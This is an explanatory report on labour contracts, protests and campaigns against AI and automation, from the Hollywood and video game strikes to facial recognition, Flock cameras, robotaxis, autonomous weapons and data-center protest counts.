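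The day before Hollywood's writers went on strike, WGA (2023) listed the union's demands on AI. The union wanted to stop companies from using AI to write or rewrite scripts, using AI output as source material, and training AI on members' work. The studios rejected all three demands and offered annual meetings about technology. ABC News' *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* (2023) reports that 113 days into the strike, the studios were promising that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script. The final contract met the demands on writing and source material but not the one on training.

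The rule on source material protects writers' pay. A writer who adapts someone else's story usually gets less credit and a lower fee than one who writes an original. Without the rule, a studio could generate a bad first draft with a chatbot and pay a writer less to "adapt" it. WGA's *Know Your Rights* (2026) explains that AI is not a writer under the contract, so nothing it produces counts as literary material. A studio can still generate a draft, but doing so saves little money.

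According to the WGA summary, the 2023 contract also requires companies to tell writers when material the company gives them contains AI-generated text, and bars companies from making writers use AI software. Writers may choose to use it if the company agrees. The contract also sets minimum staffing for writers' rooms, such as five writers for a series of 7 to 12 episodes. That clause doesn't mention AI, but it stops a studio from replacing most of a room with a chatbot. It doesn't apply to shows where one writer writes every episode, and AI could make such shows easier to produce.

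SAG-AFTRA wanted informed consent and fair pay for any "digital replica", a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or likeness that can be used to create new performances. The union's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) said that the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and use their likenesses forever. The AMPTP's *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* said that the union had distorted the AMPTP's AI offer and that the offer required specific consent.

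The contract requires consent, and the studio must describe the intended use in "reasonably specific" terms. But the studio needs no further consent for changes that leave a scene "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". One critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023) called the arrangement coercion, because an actor who refuses a replica may not get the job. Members ratified the contract by 78% to 22%, on a turnout of 38% (SAG-AFTRA, 2023).

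Actors did not get a ban on "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that look human but don't copy anyone in particular. A studio only had to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any". According to Loeb & Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract* (2023), if a studio broke this rule, the union could win only money, so an arbitrator could not order the character removed from the film.

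### Can a replica work during a strike?

Video game performers, also members of SAG-AFTRA, went on strike over AI for 320 days from July 2024. Sarah Elmaleh, a voice actor on the negotiating committee, told Reuters that AI was the "centerpiece" of their proposals, TRT World reports. Employers had already accepted that they needed performers' consent for replicas. The two sides still disagreed about which replicas counted, how much employers should pay for them and whether employers could use them during a strike.

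In March 2025, SAG-AFTRA (2025) published both sides' proposals next to each other. In the table, "scale" means the union's minimum rate, and "real-time dialogue" means lines that a replica generates while someone is playing the game.

| Issue | Union, March 2025 | Employers, March 2025 | Final contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas made from non-union recordings | Covered | Not covered | Usually need consent and bargaining |
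| Minimum pay for real-time dialogue | 5 times scale per game per year | 5 times scale, with no time limit | 7.5 times scale |
| New replica recordings during a strike | Banned | Allowed in games outside the strike | Performers can suspend consent |
| Real-time dialogue during a strike | Banned | Allowed if already built into the game | Allowed if already built into the game |

During the strike, members could choose whether to work on certain older games that the strike didn't cover. SAG-AFTRA objected that the employers' wording would "make you work, as your Digital Replica, whether you wanted to or not". The union largely won that point. It lost on real-time dialogue, where performers cannot withdraw consent during a strike once a game includes the replica, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement*. The higher pay figure comes from GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA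 board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*.

For ordinary replica dialogue, the two sides had agreed on one scale payment for every 300 lines, or up to 3,000 words at an average of ten words a line. Employers must also report which characters used replicas within 90 days of a game's release, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. Without those reports, performers would have trouble finding out that a replica had been used. In July 2025, 95% of voting members approved the contract, according to Fuster's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike* (2025).

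### The Hollywood contracts of 2026

Both Hollywood unions reached new four-year contracts in 2026 without a strike. The writers gained little on AI. According to the WGA summary, their contract keeps the 2023 protections and requires companies to notify the guild when they license writers' work to train commercial AI. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but cannot block it.

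The actors gained more. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists these changes:

- Studios will need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica, for films that start shooting from July 2027. The old contract let them do it without asking.
- A replica made from existing footage, with no scan of the actor, gets the same protections as one made from a scan.
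- Studios cannot use a replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could have refused the work.
- "Scripted" now means the script the actor had by the day of the scene, so a studio can't rewrite it later and claim that the altered performance matches.

On AI training, the actors also won only notice and a discussion. Their clause applies when a studio is paid to license performances to an unaffiliated company for a public, commercial AI system, so it would not cover a studio that trained a model for its own use. Actors in advertisements did better in a separate 2025 contract, which, according to SAG-AFTRA, bars anyone from training AI on a performer's data without consent.

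Many people expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A studio using a synthetic performer would have paid a fund what a human actor would have earned. Studio sources told TheWrap for its article *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* that the tax was a nonstarter because studios were not yet using such performers. The contract instead requires a synthetic performer to bring "significant additional value" compared with both a real actor in person and a replica of that actor. Nobody has defined the phrase. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks the uncertainty will discourage studios from using synthetic performers, since a producer faces about a month of bargaining and arbitration and could owe more than a human actor's fee.

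### Dockworkers, drivers and nurses

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and won a 62% pay rise over six years. They reached an agreement on automation in January 2025. Port automation mostly uses older technology than today's AI, but like disputes over AI, this one was about machines doing union members' work.

The ILA dockworkers' six-year contract bans equipment "devoid of human interaction", but the previous contract already banned full automation, according to S&P Global (2023). The union's new gain was one job for every semi-automated crane, including cranes already in use. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* points out that this still leaves fewer jobs than ordinary cranes would, and that the new workers in New Jersey will maintain machines instead of operating them. The union had earlier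 said that it would accept no semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*.

Truck drivers have had less success. The Teamsters union backed a California bill to require a trained human in heavy driverless trucks. Legislators passed it by large majorities in 2023, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying the state's motor vehicle department already had enough power to regulate such trucks. He vetoed a similar bill in 2024.

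Nurses mostly object to software that sets staffing levels or overrides their judgement about patients. Hundreds protested outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco in April 2024, and Kaiser replied that its clinicians still made the decisions. In January 2026, about 15,000 nurses went on strike at three New York hospital systems, and their demands included limits on AI. The nurses settled in February, and their union listed AI safeguards among the terms, alongside staffing and health benefits.

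In December 2025, the British actors' union Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse to be scanned on set in order to win AI protections. More than 99% said yes, on a turnout of 75%. The ballot put pressure on producers, but it was only indicative and did not authorise anyone to refuse.

TikTok's content moderators in Berlin were in a much weaker position. They went on strike in July 2025 after the company planned to replace about 150 of them with AI and outside contractors. By then the dispute was largely about the terms of their departure, and their union, ver.di, was asking for up to three years' pay as severance and a longer notice period.

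### Artists without a contract

In December 2022, illustrators began flooding ArtStation, a portfolio website for artists, with images reading "No AI art" after AI-generated pictures appeared among its featured work. ArtStation continued to allow AI pictures but introduced a "NoAI" tag, which marks a picture as off limits for AI training. The tag works only if developers respect it.

Lawsuits have produced more money. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic was therefore paying for piracy, and the settlement did not establish that authors must be paid for training. Three artists sued the makers of image generators in January 2023. Their case has moved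 more slowly, although a judge let its main copyright claims proceed in 2024.

British artists stopped a change to copyright law that they opposed, but did not get the new law they wanted. In December 2024 the government proposed letting AI companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. More than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest in February 2025, and hundreds of well-known artists, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, signed a letter that May. The House of Lords voted several times for an amendment requiring companies to disclose what they train on. The government eventually defeated the amendment, but had to promise a report on the economic effects. In March 2026 it said it no longer preferred the opt-out plan.

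Boycotts work best when the customers are also fans of the artists whose work is at stake. In 2023 Wizards of the Coast, which publishes Dungeons & Dragons, told its illustrators not to use AI after fans spotted AI art in a book. In December 2025 the publisher of a new Postal video game cancelled it within days because players believed it contained AI art. Most of Coca-Cola's customers don't follow illustrators, and the company released an AI-generated Christmas advertisement in 2025 even though its 2024 one had been widely mocked.

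Users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, threatened to leave after its chief executive announced in April 2025 that the company would be "AI-first" and gradually stop using contractors for work AI could do. Its daily users still grew by 40% over the year to that summer, though the annual growth rate had been 49% a quarter earlier. The company attributed some of the slowdown to the backlash but kept using AI.

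### Where does the leverage come from?

A strike works by withholding labour that the employer still needs. Suppose a full stoppage costs an employer $L$ a week, the strike would last $T$ weeks, and machines or other workers can do a share $r$ of the work. The employer then avoids a loss of

$$(1-r)\,L\,T$$

by settling. With losses of $20 million a week for ten weeks, a settlement is worth up to $200 million to the employer if nobody can replace the strikers. If software can do 70% of the work, it is worth only $60 million. The strikers lose the same wages either way.

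If this account is right, employers should want to be able to use machines during strikes. Game companies fought to keep using replicas of performers' voices while the performers were on strike, and Labor Notes says that port employers want automation partly to weaken strikes. Performers have little leverage if their replicas can finish the game, so the suspension of consent may matter more to future bargaining than any of the pay rates.

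The same account explains why concessions on AI training have been so hard to win. Writers can refuse to write the next script, but a strike can't take back the scripts that studios already own. Truck drivers have a similar problem, because a driverless-truck company employs few drivers who could strike. Like freelance artists, they had to ask politicians for help.

The contracts don't yet show unions losing power as AI improves. AI was much better in 2026 than in 2023, and the writers got little on AI, but the actors got stronger terms than before. The writers may have had other priorities, since they obtained at least $321 million in extra funding for a health plan that was running short. The dock settlement is also an imperfect test of union power, because President-elect Trump had publicly backed the dockworkers against automation and their leader gave him full credit for the deal.

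Studios may also have conceded some rules in 2023 because they were not yet giving up much. If so, the early contracts are a poor guide to what unions can win once replacing people saves a lot of money. The game contract expires in October 2028 and the others in 2030. Hollywood contracts normally last three years, but the unions agreed to four, so AI will have an extra year to improve before their members can strike again.

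### What do the restrictions cost other people?

Employers say that consumers and other workers pay for these protections. Fortune's *Dockworkers approve 6-year contract* (2025) reports port operators' argument that American ports are falling behind automated ones such as Rotterdam and Singapore. The National Association of Manufacturers, a lobby for companies that ship goods, estimates in *Dockworkers Ratify Labor Contract* that the three-day dock strike cost up to $2 billion, though some of the trade behind that figure was probably delayed, not lost.

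The rule of one job per crane looks cheap. The Port of Virginia has 116 semi-automated cranes and plans 36 more. Adding one full-time job for each of those 152 cranes would cost about $19 million a year at the top rate of $63 an hour, before overtime and benefits. The port handles roughly 3.5 million standard containers a year, so that is about $5.50 per container. Adding three people per crane to cover every shift would raise the cost to about $16 per container. Shipping a container across an ocean usually costs well over a thousand dollars.

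The ban on full automation could cost more if automated ports are more efficient, but the evidence that they are is weak. The International Transport Forum, a body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Automated ports can still save on wages, which would benefit shippers but not dockworkers.

In Hollywood, other workers bore much of the cost of the strikes. Camera crews, drivers and caterers lost months of pay. They had no vote on the strikes, and most got none of the AI protections. An economist at the Milken Institute, a think tank, estimated the damage to California's economy at more than $5 billion. The dispute over AI accounts for only part of that damage, because the strikes were also about pay.

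Economists make a more general objection to protecting particular jobs. If AI makes films or games cheaper, customers can buy more of them or spend the savings elsewhere, which supports jobs outside the union. A small game studio might use AI voices for minor characters it could not have afforded to cast. A rule requiring human actors would leave those characters silent and create no work. This objection applies less to consent rules than to outright bans, because the studio can still use a replica if it pays the person it copies. But if an actor refuses to let a replica dub a film, some viewers may get only subtitles, although the refusal also preserves work for foreign dubbing actors.

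Strict copyright rules could also favour the largest AI companies, because a firm that can pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit can afford licences that a start-up can't. Supporters of the British opt-out plan added that developers would train their models in countries with looser laws, leaving British artists unpaid and Britain without the industry. Artists replied that the government was asking them to subsidise that industry with their work.

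## When have protests stopped a particular use of AI?

Protesters have stopped several uses of AI, usually where one company or public body could easily give them up. English students got a grading algorithm withdrawn in four days, but campaigners have sought a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013 without getting one. Some victories were limited because another supplier took over the work or a later council reversed the decision.

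### Google and Project Maven

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to use software to identify people and vehicles in drone footage, which its analysts had no time to watch in full. Google supplied part of the software. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google told staff in June that it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

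Google gave up little revenue by leaving Maven, a contract reportedly worth at least $9 million, or less than 0.01% of the company's 2017 revenue. Executives hoped it would lead to much larger military contracts, but keeping it risked losing engineers whom competitors would have hired.

The employees' protest changed what Google did, but the Pentagon carried on with other suppliers. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work, and by 2025 its Maven contract had a ceiling of about $1.3 billion. Jungherr and colleagues note that by 2026, American air strikes on Iran reportedly relied on AI to help select targets.

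In February 2025 Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance, less than seven years after adopting it. Two executives argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. Employees had less influence by then. In April 2024 Google had fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

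### Police facial recognition

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups campaigned for San Francisco's 2019 ban on facial recognition by city agencies. They argued that the software makes more mistakes with women and darker-skinned people, and that even accurate software would let police track anyone. The city's police weren't using facial recognition at the time. More than a dozen other cities, including Boston and Minneapolis, passed bans over the next two years.

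Some restrictions on police use of facial recognition didn't last. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020. After murders rose, the city council let police use it again for violent crimes in July 2022. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's approval, but a year later the state allowed it under new rules.

Police have also found ways around the rules. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run searches for them. A year later it reported that New Orleans police had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, which went beyond what the council had allowed.

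Detroit never banned facial recognition, although one of the best-known wrongful arrests caused by it happened there. In January 2020 police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shoplifter. Williams sued, and in 2024 the city agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone.

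### The 2020 exam grades

When the British government cancelled exams during the pandemic, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, needed another way to grade school leavers. Teachers sent in a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be too generous, so it mostly used only the rankings and worked out for itself how many of each grade a school should get:

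$$P_k = C_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$$

$P_k$ is the share of this year's class that gets grade $k$, and $C_k$ is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in the previous three years. Ofqual used pupils' results from earlier exams to predict the share who would get grade $k$, both for this year's class ($q_k$) and for the earlier classes ($p_k$). The formula multiplies the adjustment, $q_k - p_k$, by $r$, the fraction of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual had.

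Suppose nobody at a school has got an A in physics for three years, so $C_A$ is zero. This year's 20 pupils did slightly better in their earlier exams than previous pupils had, which raises the predicted share of As by 2 percentage points, and Ofqual has all their earlier results. Since 2% of 20 pupils is 0.4 of a pupil, in practice nobody gets an A, however good the best pupil is.

This statistical model involved no machine learning, and officials had chosen its formula. But students objected that it judged them by what other people had done, a complaint that also comes up in disputes over AI.

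Ofqual also kept teachers' grades unchanged in classes of about five or fewer, and gave them some weight in classes of up to about 15. Private schools have more small classes. The share of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 0.3 points at further education and sixth-form colleges.

Ofqual published the A-level results on 13 August 2020, and 39% of the grades set by its model were lower than the teachers' grades. Some students lost university places as a result. Students protested outside the Department for Education, and lawyers prepared to sue. On 17 August the government gave every pupil the teacher's grade unless the model's was higher. The Scottish government had made a similar reversal six days earlier.

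The change lasted into 2021, when the government cancelled exams again and used teachers' grades without an algorithm. Switching to teachers' grades had raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25% in 2019 to 38% in 2020, and universities had to find room for students they hadn't expected.

### Licence-plate cameras

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, makes roadside cameras that use AI to record the number plate, make and colour of passing vehicles. More than 5,000 American law enforcement agencies use its technology. Police can search the records to see where a car has been, which helps them find stolen vehicles and missing people. According to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026), the company has over 120,000 cameras and, like data centers, has become a target of public anger.

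Many opponents of Flock surveillance cameras object to being watched at all, but their campaign can also point to people harmed by police misuse. Anderson (2026), in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, reports that officers have used the system to stalk former partners, and that a Texas sheriff's office used it to track a woman who may have had an abortion. Authorities in Kentucky allege that one officer tracked his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times, according to ABC News' *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse* (2026). This kind of misuse doesn't depend on the AI malfunctioning, so better software wouldn't address the complaint.

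The cameras also make mistakes. A Californian police department found in 2024 that 71% of the alerts it received from Flock involved a misread plate. Even fairly accurate cameras produce many false alerts when police search for rare cars among millions of ordinary ones. If the cameras read a million plates, correctly spot 100 wanted cars and misread 250 other plates as wanted ones, then 250 of the 350 alerts, or 71%, are wrong, even though this mistake happened only once in 4,000 readings.

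Opponents of Flock's cameras have lobbied councils, marched, and held signs in front of the lenses. The ACLU's *How to Fight Deployment of Flock* (2026) gives communities tactics for ending or limiting the cameras' use. Other people have sawn cameras down or shot at them. ACLED, an organisation that collects data on protests, recorded a surge in anti-Flock protests in August 2026, to more than double the previous peak. A national week of action that month probably caused part of the surge. Its organiser, DeFlock, a campaign group that maps the cameras, said that more than 25,000 people had registered.

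Many councils gave way, though nobody agrees on how many:

| Who counted | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, cited by ABC News | Cities and counties that dropped or switched off plate readers in 2026, to early August | over 50 |
| DeFlock, cited by Anderson | Cities that had done so by 21 August | at least 100 |
| Secure Justice, a campaign group | Cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, to late August | 214 |

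TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that 90 of the 214 cancellations counted by Secure Justice came in August. The total equals only about 4% of the number of agencies that use Flock. Protests and cancellations peaked in the same month, but news of police abuse could have caused both.

Cancelling a Flock contract may not end the surveillance. Some cities have switched to rival companies, which privacy experts consider no better (Diaz, 2026, *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*). Others have given up plate readers altogether. The council in Albany, California, let its Flock contract end and rejected a replacement from Motorola, partly because of worries about immigration enforcement (Aleksey, 2026, *Flock is out*). Tempe, Arizona, switched off its 33 readers and won't hire another company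 (Centers, 2026, *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*).

Cities of different sizes and political leanings have voted to stop using Flock cameras. The council in Wylie, Texas, voted against renewing its contract, as Jones reports in *Wylie is getting 'DeFlocked'* (2026). San Diego's council voted unanimously in November to shut its cameras off, according to the campaign site DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026). Truthout's *Resistance to Flock cameras and police surveillance is exploding* describes a 3–2 vote against the cameras in Bandera, Texas, but also a defeat for protesters in Asheville, North Carolina, where residents chanted "Shame!" while the council voted 6–1 to build a police centre with a wall of screens.

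Ending a contract doesn't always remove the equipment. In *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*, the motoring journalist Joel Feder (2026) recounts that the city of Plymouth cancelled its contract with Flock after the company's cameras wrongly flagged him. A month later, Flock still wouldn't say when it would take the cameras down, so the police chief unplugged them.

The campaign has also changed how Flock runs the cameras that remain. In August, Flock cut the default data retention period from 30 days to seven and began cutting off access for officers who appear to misuse the system. Keeping data for less time limits how far back a jealous officer can search, but it doesn't prevent searches of recent data.

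### Robotaxis

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could stop a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Taxi drivers objected to the cars because they feared for their jobs, and the fire department objected because the cars blocked fire engines. But the state regulates driverless cars in California, and on 10 August its utilities commission voted 3–1 to let the companies Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at any hour.

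The cone protests had not stopped Cruise's robotaxis, but an accident that October did. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits, partly because, it said, the company had withheld footage of the dragging. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and expanded. After one of its cars killed KitKat, a much-loved shop cat, in October 2025, a city supervisor called for letting county voters decide whether to allow robotaxis, but Waymo's cars kept running.

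Opponents did better in New York, where companies needed a change in the law to run driverless taxis. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing them outside New York City in January 2026, but withdrew the plan in February for lack of support in the legislature. Taxi and transport unions, which had opposed the plan, only needed legislators to leave the law unchanged, whereas campaigners in San Francisco needed the state to revoke permits it had already granted.

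### AI in schools

The two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI in September 2026. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* reports that New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Parents' groups had pressed for limits, but teachers and officials were also worried, so the campaigning's effect is hard to judge.

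New York City imposed a similar restriction in January 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks. It lifted the block that May, when the schools chancellor called it a "knee-jerk" reaction. The new ban is harder to dismiss as panic, since the district has had more than three years to see how students use chatbots. But students can still use chatbots on their phones to write essays at home.

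### Autonomous weapons

Since 2013, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Countries have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure at the convention's review conference in November would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

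Most governments supported the campaigners' call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but all 128 parties had to agree to it. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the group's own count of 98 supporting states halfway through the conference. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, puts the number above 100.

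*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of a binding protocol on AI weapons made concessions during a week of talks. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate the protocol by 2028. By Friday night, supporters had weakened this to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference ended just before 5am on Saturday with an agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may never be legally binding.

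Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in the title, and says the United States helped to weaken drafts in September and during the week. In both accounts, though, Russia was the one that refused on the last night. Jungherr and colleagues found that Americans like fully autonomous killing less than other military uses of AI, but their government still helped to weaken the drafts.

Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate one outside the CCW, as Canada and others did with landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. Since late 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it because they fear a Russian attack.

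### What separates the successes from the failures?

Four features might explain these results: an identifiable victim, a single body that can make the decision, an alternative that is easy to adopt, and a decision that is easy to reverse. The table shows which of these each case had. Some entries are judgements, and an easy alternative is more obvious once somebody has adopted it.

| Case | Named victim | One decider | Cheap alternative | Easy to undo | Result |
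|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Maven | No | Yes | Yes, for Google | Yes | Google left for some years, Maven went on |
| Facial recognition, San Francisco | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ban, with workarounds |
| Facial recognition, New Orleans | No | Yes | Less so as murders rose | Yes | Ban, then partly lifted |
| Facial recognition, Detroit | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | New rules, no ban |
| Exam grades | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dropped for good |
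| Flock cameras | In some cities | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Some cities quit, most stay |
| Robotaxis, San Francisco | Yes | Yes, the state | Yes | Yes | Cruise suspended, Waymo expanded |
| AI in schools | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Restricted since September |
| Autonomous weapons | Few | No | No | No | No treaty |

Protests can succeed without a named victim, as those by Google's employees and San Francisco's campaigners did. A named victim also doesn't guarantee success, since Detroit kept facial recognition after the arrest of Robert Williams. Victims may help protests succeed faster, as they did with the exam grades and in Plymouth.

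Every successful protest concerned a decision that a single person or body could make, but so did the unsuccessful ones in Asheville and Detroit. Having a single decision-maker seems to make success possible but not likely. Where there isn't one, governments that want a ban can agree to one among themselves, as they did with the landmine treaty, but such an agreement binds only the governments that join it.

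Whether a win lasts seems to depend most on how much the other side needs what it gives up. San Francisco's police weren't using facial recognition when the city banned it. New Orleans relaxed its restrictions when murders rose, and Google did the same when military work had become more attractive. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army depended on them, so even a body that works by consensus can agree to a ban when its members have little to lose.

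Protesters are more likely to win when a decision is easy to undo, but their win can then be reversed just as easily. A council that cancels a camera contract by one vote can sign another after the next election.

San Francisco's robotaxis have all four features, but Waymo still operates there. One difference is that the state commissioners who approved the cars didn't depend on the people objecting to them, whereas Google needed its engineers in 2018 and councillors need votes. This explanation is based on these cases, so they can't be used to test it. Flock's contracts could be, because if the explanation is right, councillors who face an election within a few months should cancel more often than those with years left to serve.

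## How much protest has there been, and how much of it was violent?

Americans held close to 75 demonstrations against data centers in the first four months of 2026, and 142 on one day that July. Violence has been rare by comparison. The most serious cases were attacks on the homes of an AI executive and a city councillor, and none took place at a demonstration.

### How researchers count protests

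ACLED's researchers compile protest event data from news reports and other sources. Each event covers one place on one day, so a three-day sit-in counts as three events and simultaneous marches in ten cities count as ten. At least three people have to take part. ACLED calls the event a protest if the participants stay peaceful and a riot if they turn violent. An attack by one person, such as shooting at a house, isn't counted as a demonstration.

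The Crowd Counting Consortium covers only the United States. Jeremy Pressman of the University of Connecticut and Erica Chenoweth of Harvard began the work by estimating attendance at the Women's March of January 2017. The consortium now uses software to search print and broadcast news, and its staff check activists' social media accounts and organisers' calendars. Members of the public can also submit protests, which staff add after confirming that they happened. According to the consortium's *US Protest Events*, social media often reveals events that commercial news outlets miss.

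Counts that rely on the news can miss most protests. *Images of Protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) compared permit records for demonstrations in Washington, D.C. with newspaper and television coverage, and found that the media had reported only a small minority of the demonstrations. Large demonstrations were much more likely to get coverage, and those on subjects already in the news were also more likely to get it. So once editors take an interest in data centers, reporters will cover small protests against them that they would have ignored before, and the count will rise even if the number of protests doesn't.

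Crowd size is even harder to measure. ACLED (2026) has sorted crowds into five categories since July. The examples below are protests against AI or data centers.

| Category | People | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very small | Fewer than 20 | Atlanta, July 2026, about a dozen |
| Small | 20 to 99 | Outside OpenAI, October 2026, about two dozen |
| Medium | 100 to 999 | London, February 2026, 300 |
| Large | 1,000 to 9,999 | London, November 2026, about 1,000 |
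| Massive | 10,000 or more | None known |

The November march in London could easily be in the wrong row, since a count of 950 would make it "medium". ACLED uses a language model to pick the category from a written summary of each event, and reports that the model is right 98% of the time. That figure measures how well the model reads summaries, not whether the organiser or police officer who supplied the number counted properly. If no source gives a size, ACLED labels the crowd "small" by default, so some of the labels in that category are guesses.

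The Crowd Counting Consortium has a size for only about 30% of its events, and these tend to be the larger ones. Suppose it records 100 protests, and the 30 with a known size drew 400 people each, or 12,000 in total. Scaling up in proportion gives 40,000 people. But if the other 70 protests drew only 30 people each, the true total is

$$30\times 400 + 70\times 30 = 14{,}100$$

and the scaled-up estimate is almost three times too high. The 12,000 is closer to the truth, although it leaves out most of the protests.

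### Demonstrations against data centers

ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) reports close to 75 American demonstrations against the construction of data centers from January to April. Over 40% of them, or at least 30, took place in April, compared with an average of about 15 a month from January to March. Opponents of data centers demonstrated about as often in April as opponents of President Trump did. The total doesn't include protests against other targets, such as Flock's cameras, or marches for a pause in AI development.

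Data centers were still the subject of only about 4% of the 789 demonstrations ACLED recorded in the United States in April. The March total was far higher because of the "No Kings" protests against Trump. ACLED (2026) first put it at 3,167, but a month later described April's 789 as a 76% fall, which implies a March total of nearly 3,300. ACLED had apparently added about a hundred March events in the meantime, so the April figures may also have grown since.

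The rise in April could partly reflect news coverage. Somebody shot at an Indianapolis councillor's home over a data center that month, and Maine nearly passed the first statewide moratorium. *A Year of Monitoring* (2026), by the security think tank The Soufan Center, found that social media posts against data centers also surged in April and stayed more frequent afterwards. It also found that each new story was spreading further online than similar stories had earlier in the year. People who see more of these stories may be more likely to protest, and journalists may be more likely to report their protests.

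On 18 July, opponents of data centers held 142 protests in 42 states, nearly twice ACLED's total for January to April. Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) describes this as the first nationwide effort of its kind. HumansFirst organised the protests. Its co-founder used to be a leader of the Tea Party, the right-wing movement that began in 2009, and she compares the two movements.

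The 142 protests are good evidence that opposition is widespread, but poor evidence of how many people are willing to protest. If every protest had been the size of Atlanta's, about 1,700 people would have taken part nationwide. If they had all gone to one rally in Washington instead, ACLED would have counted a single event. A movement can raise its count by asking people to protest in their own towns, so the count for a coordinated day like this one isn't comparable to the count for an ordinary month.

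ACLED expected demonstrations against data centers to become more frequent before the November midterm elections. In Europe, campaigners held a coordinated protest on 6 and 7 November. Xinhua's *Europe faces growing backlash against data centers amid resource concerns* (2026) reports that hundreds of people gathered in Dublin for Ireland's first national protest against data centers. In Warsaw, residents of nearby Piaseczno collected signatures for a pause in permits.

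Petitions attract much larger numbers. More than 500,000 people signed one against a proposed data center in Tennessee, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). But people can sign in a few seconds from anywhere in the world.

### Counting stopped data centers

Several organisations count the data center projects that opponents have stopped or slowed. One of them counted 75 between January and March, and the match with ACLED's 75 demonstrations is a coincidence. These counts don't measure the number of demonstrations, because residents can stop a project at council meetings without demonstrating, or hold a dozen demonstrations against one that goes ahead.

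| Tracker | Period | What it counted | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or stalled | at least 48 | $156 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | at least 25 | not given |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January–March 2026 | Cancelled | 20 | $41.7 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
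| Relae | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

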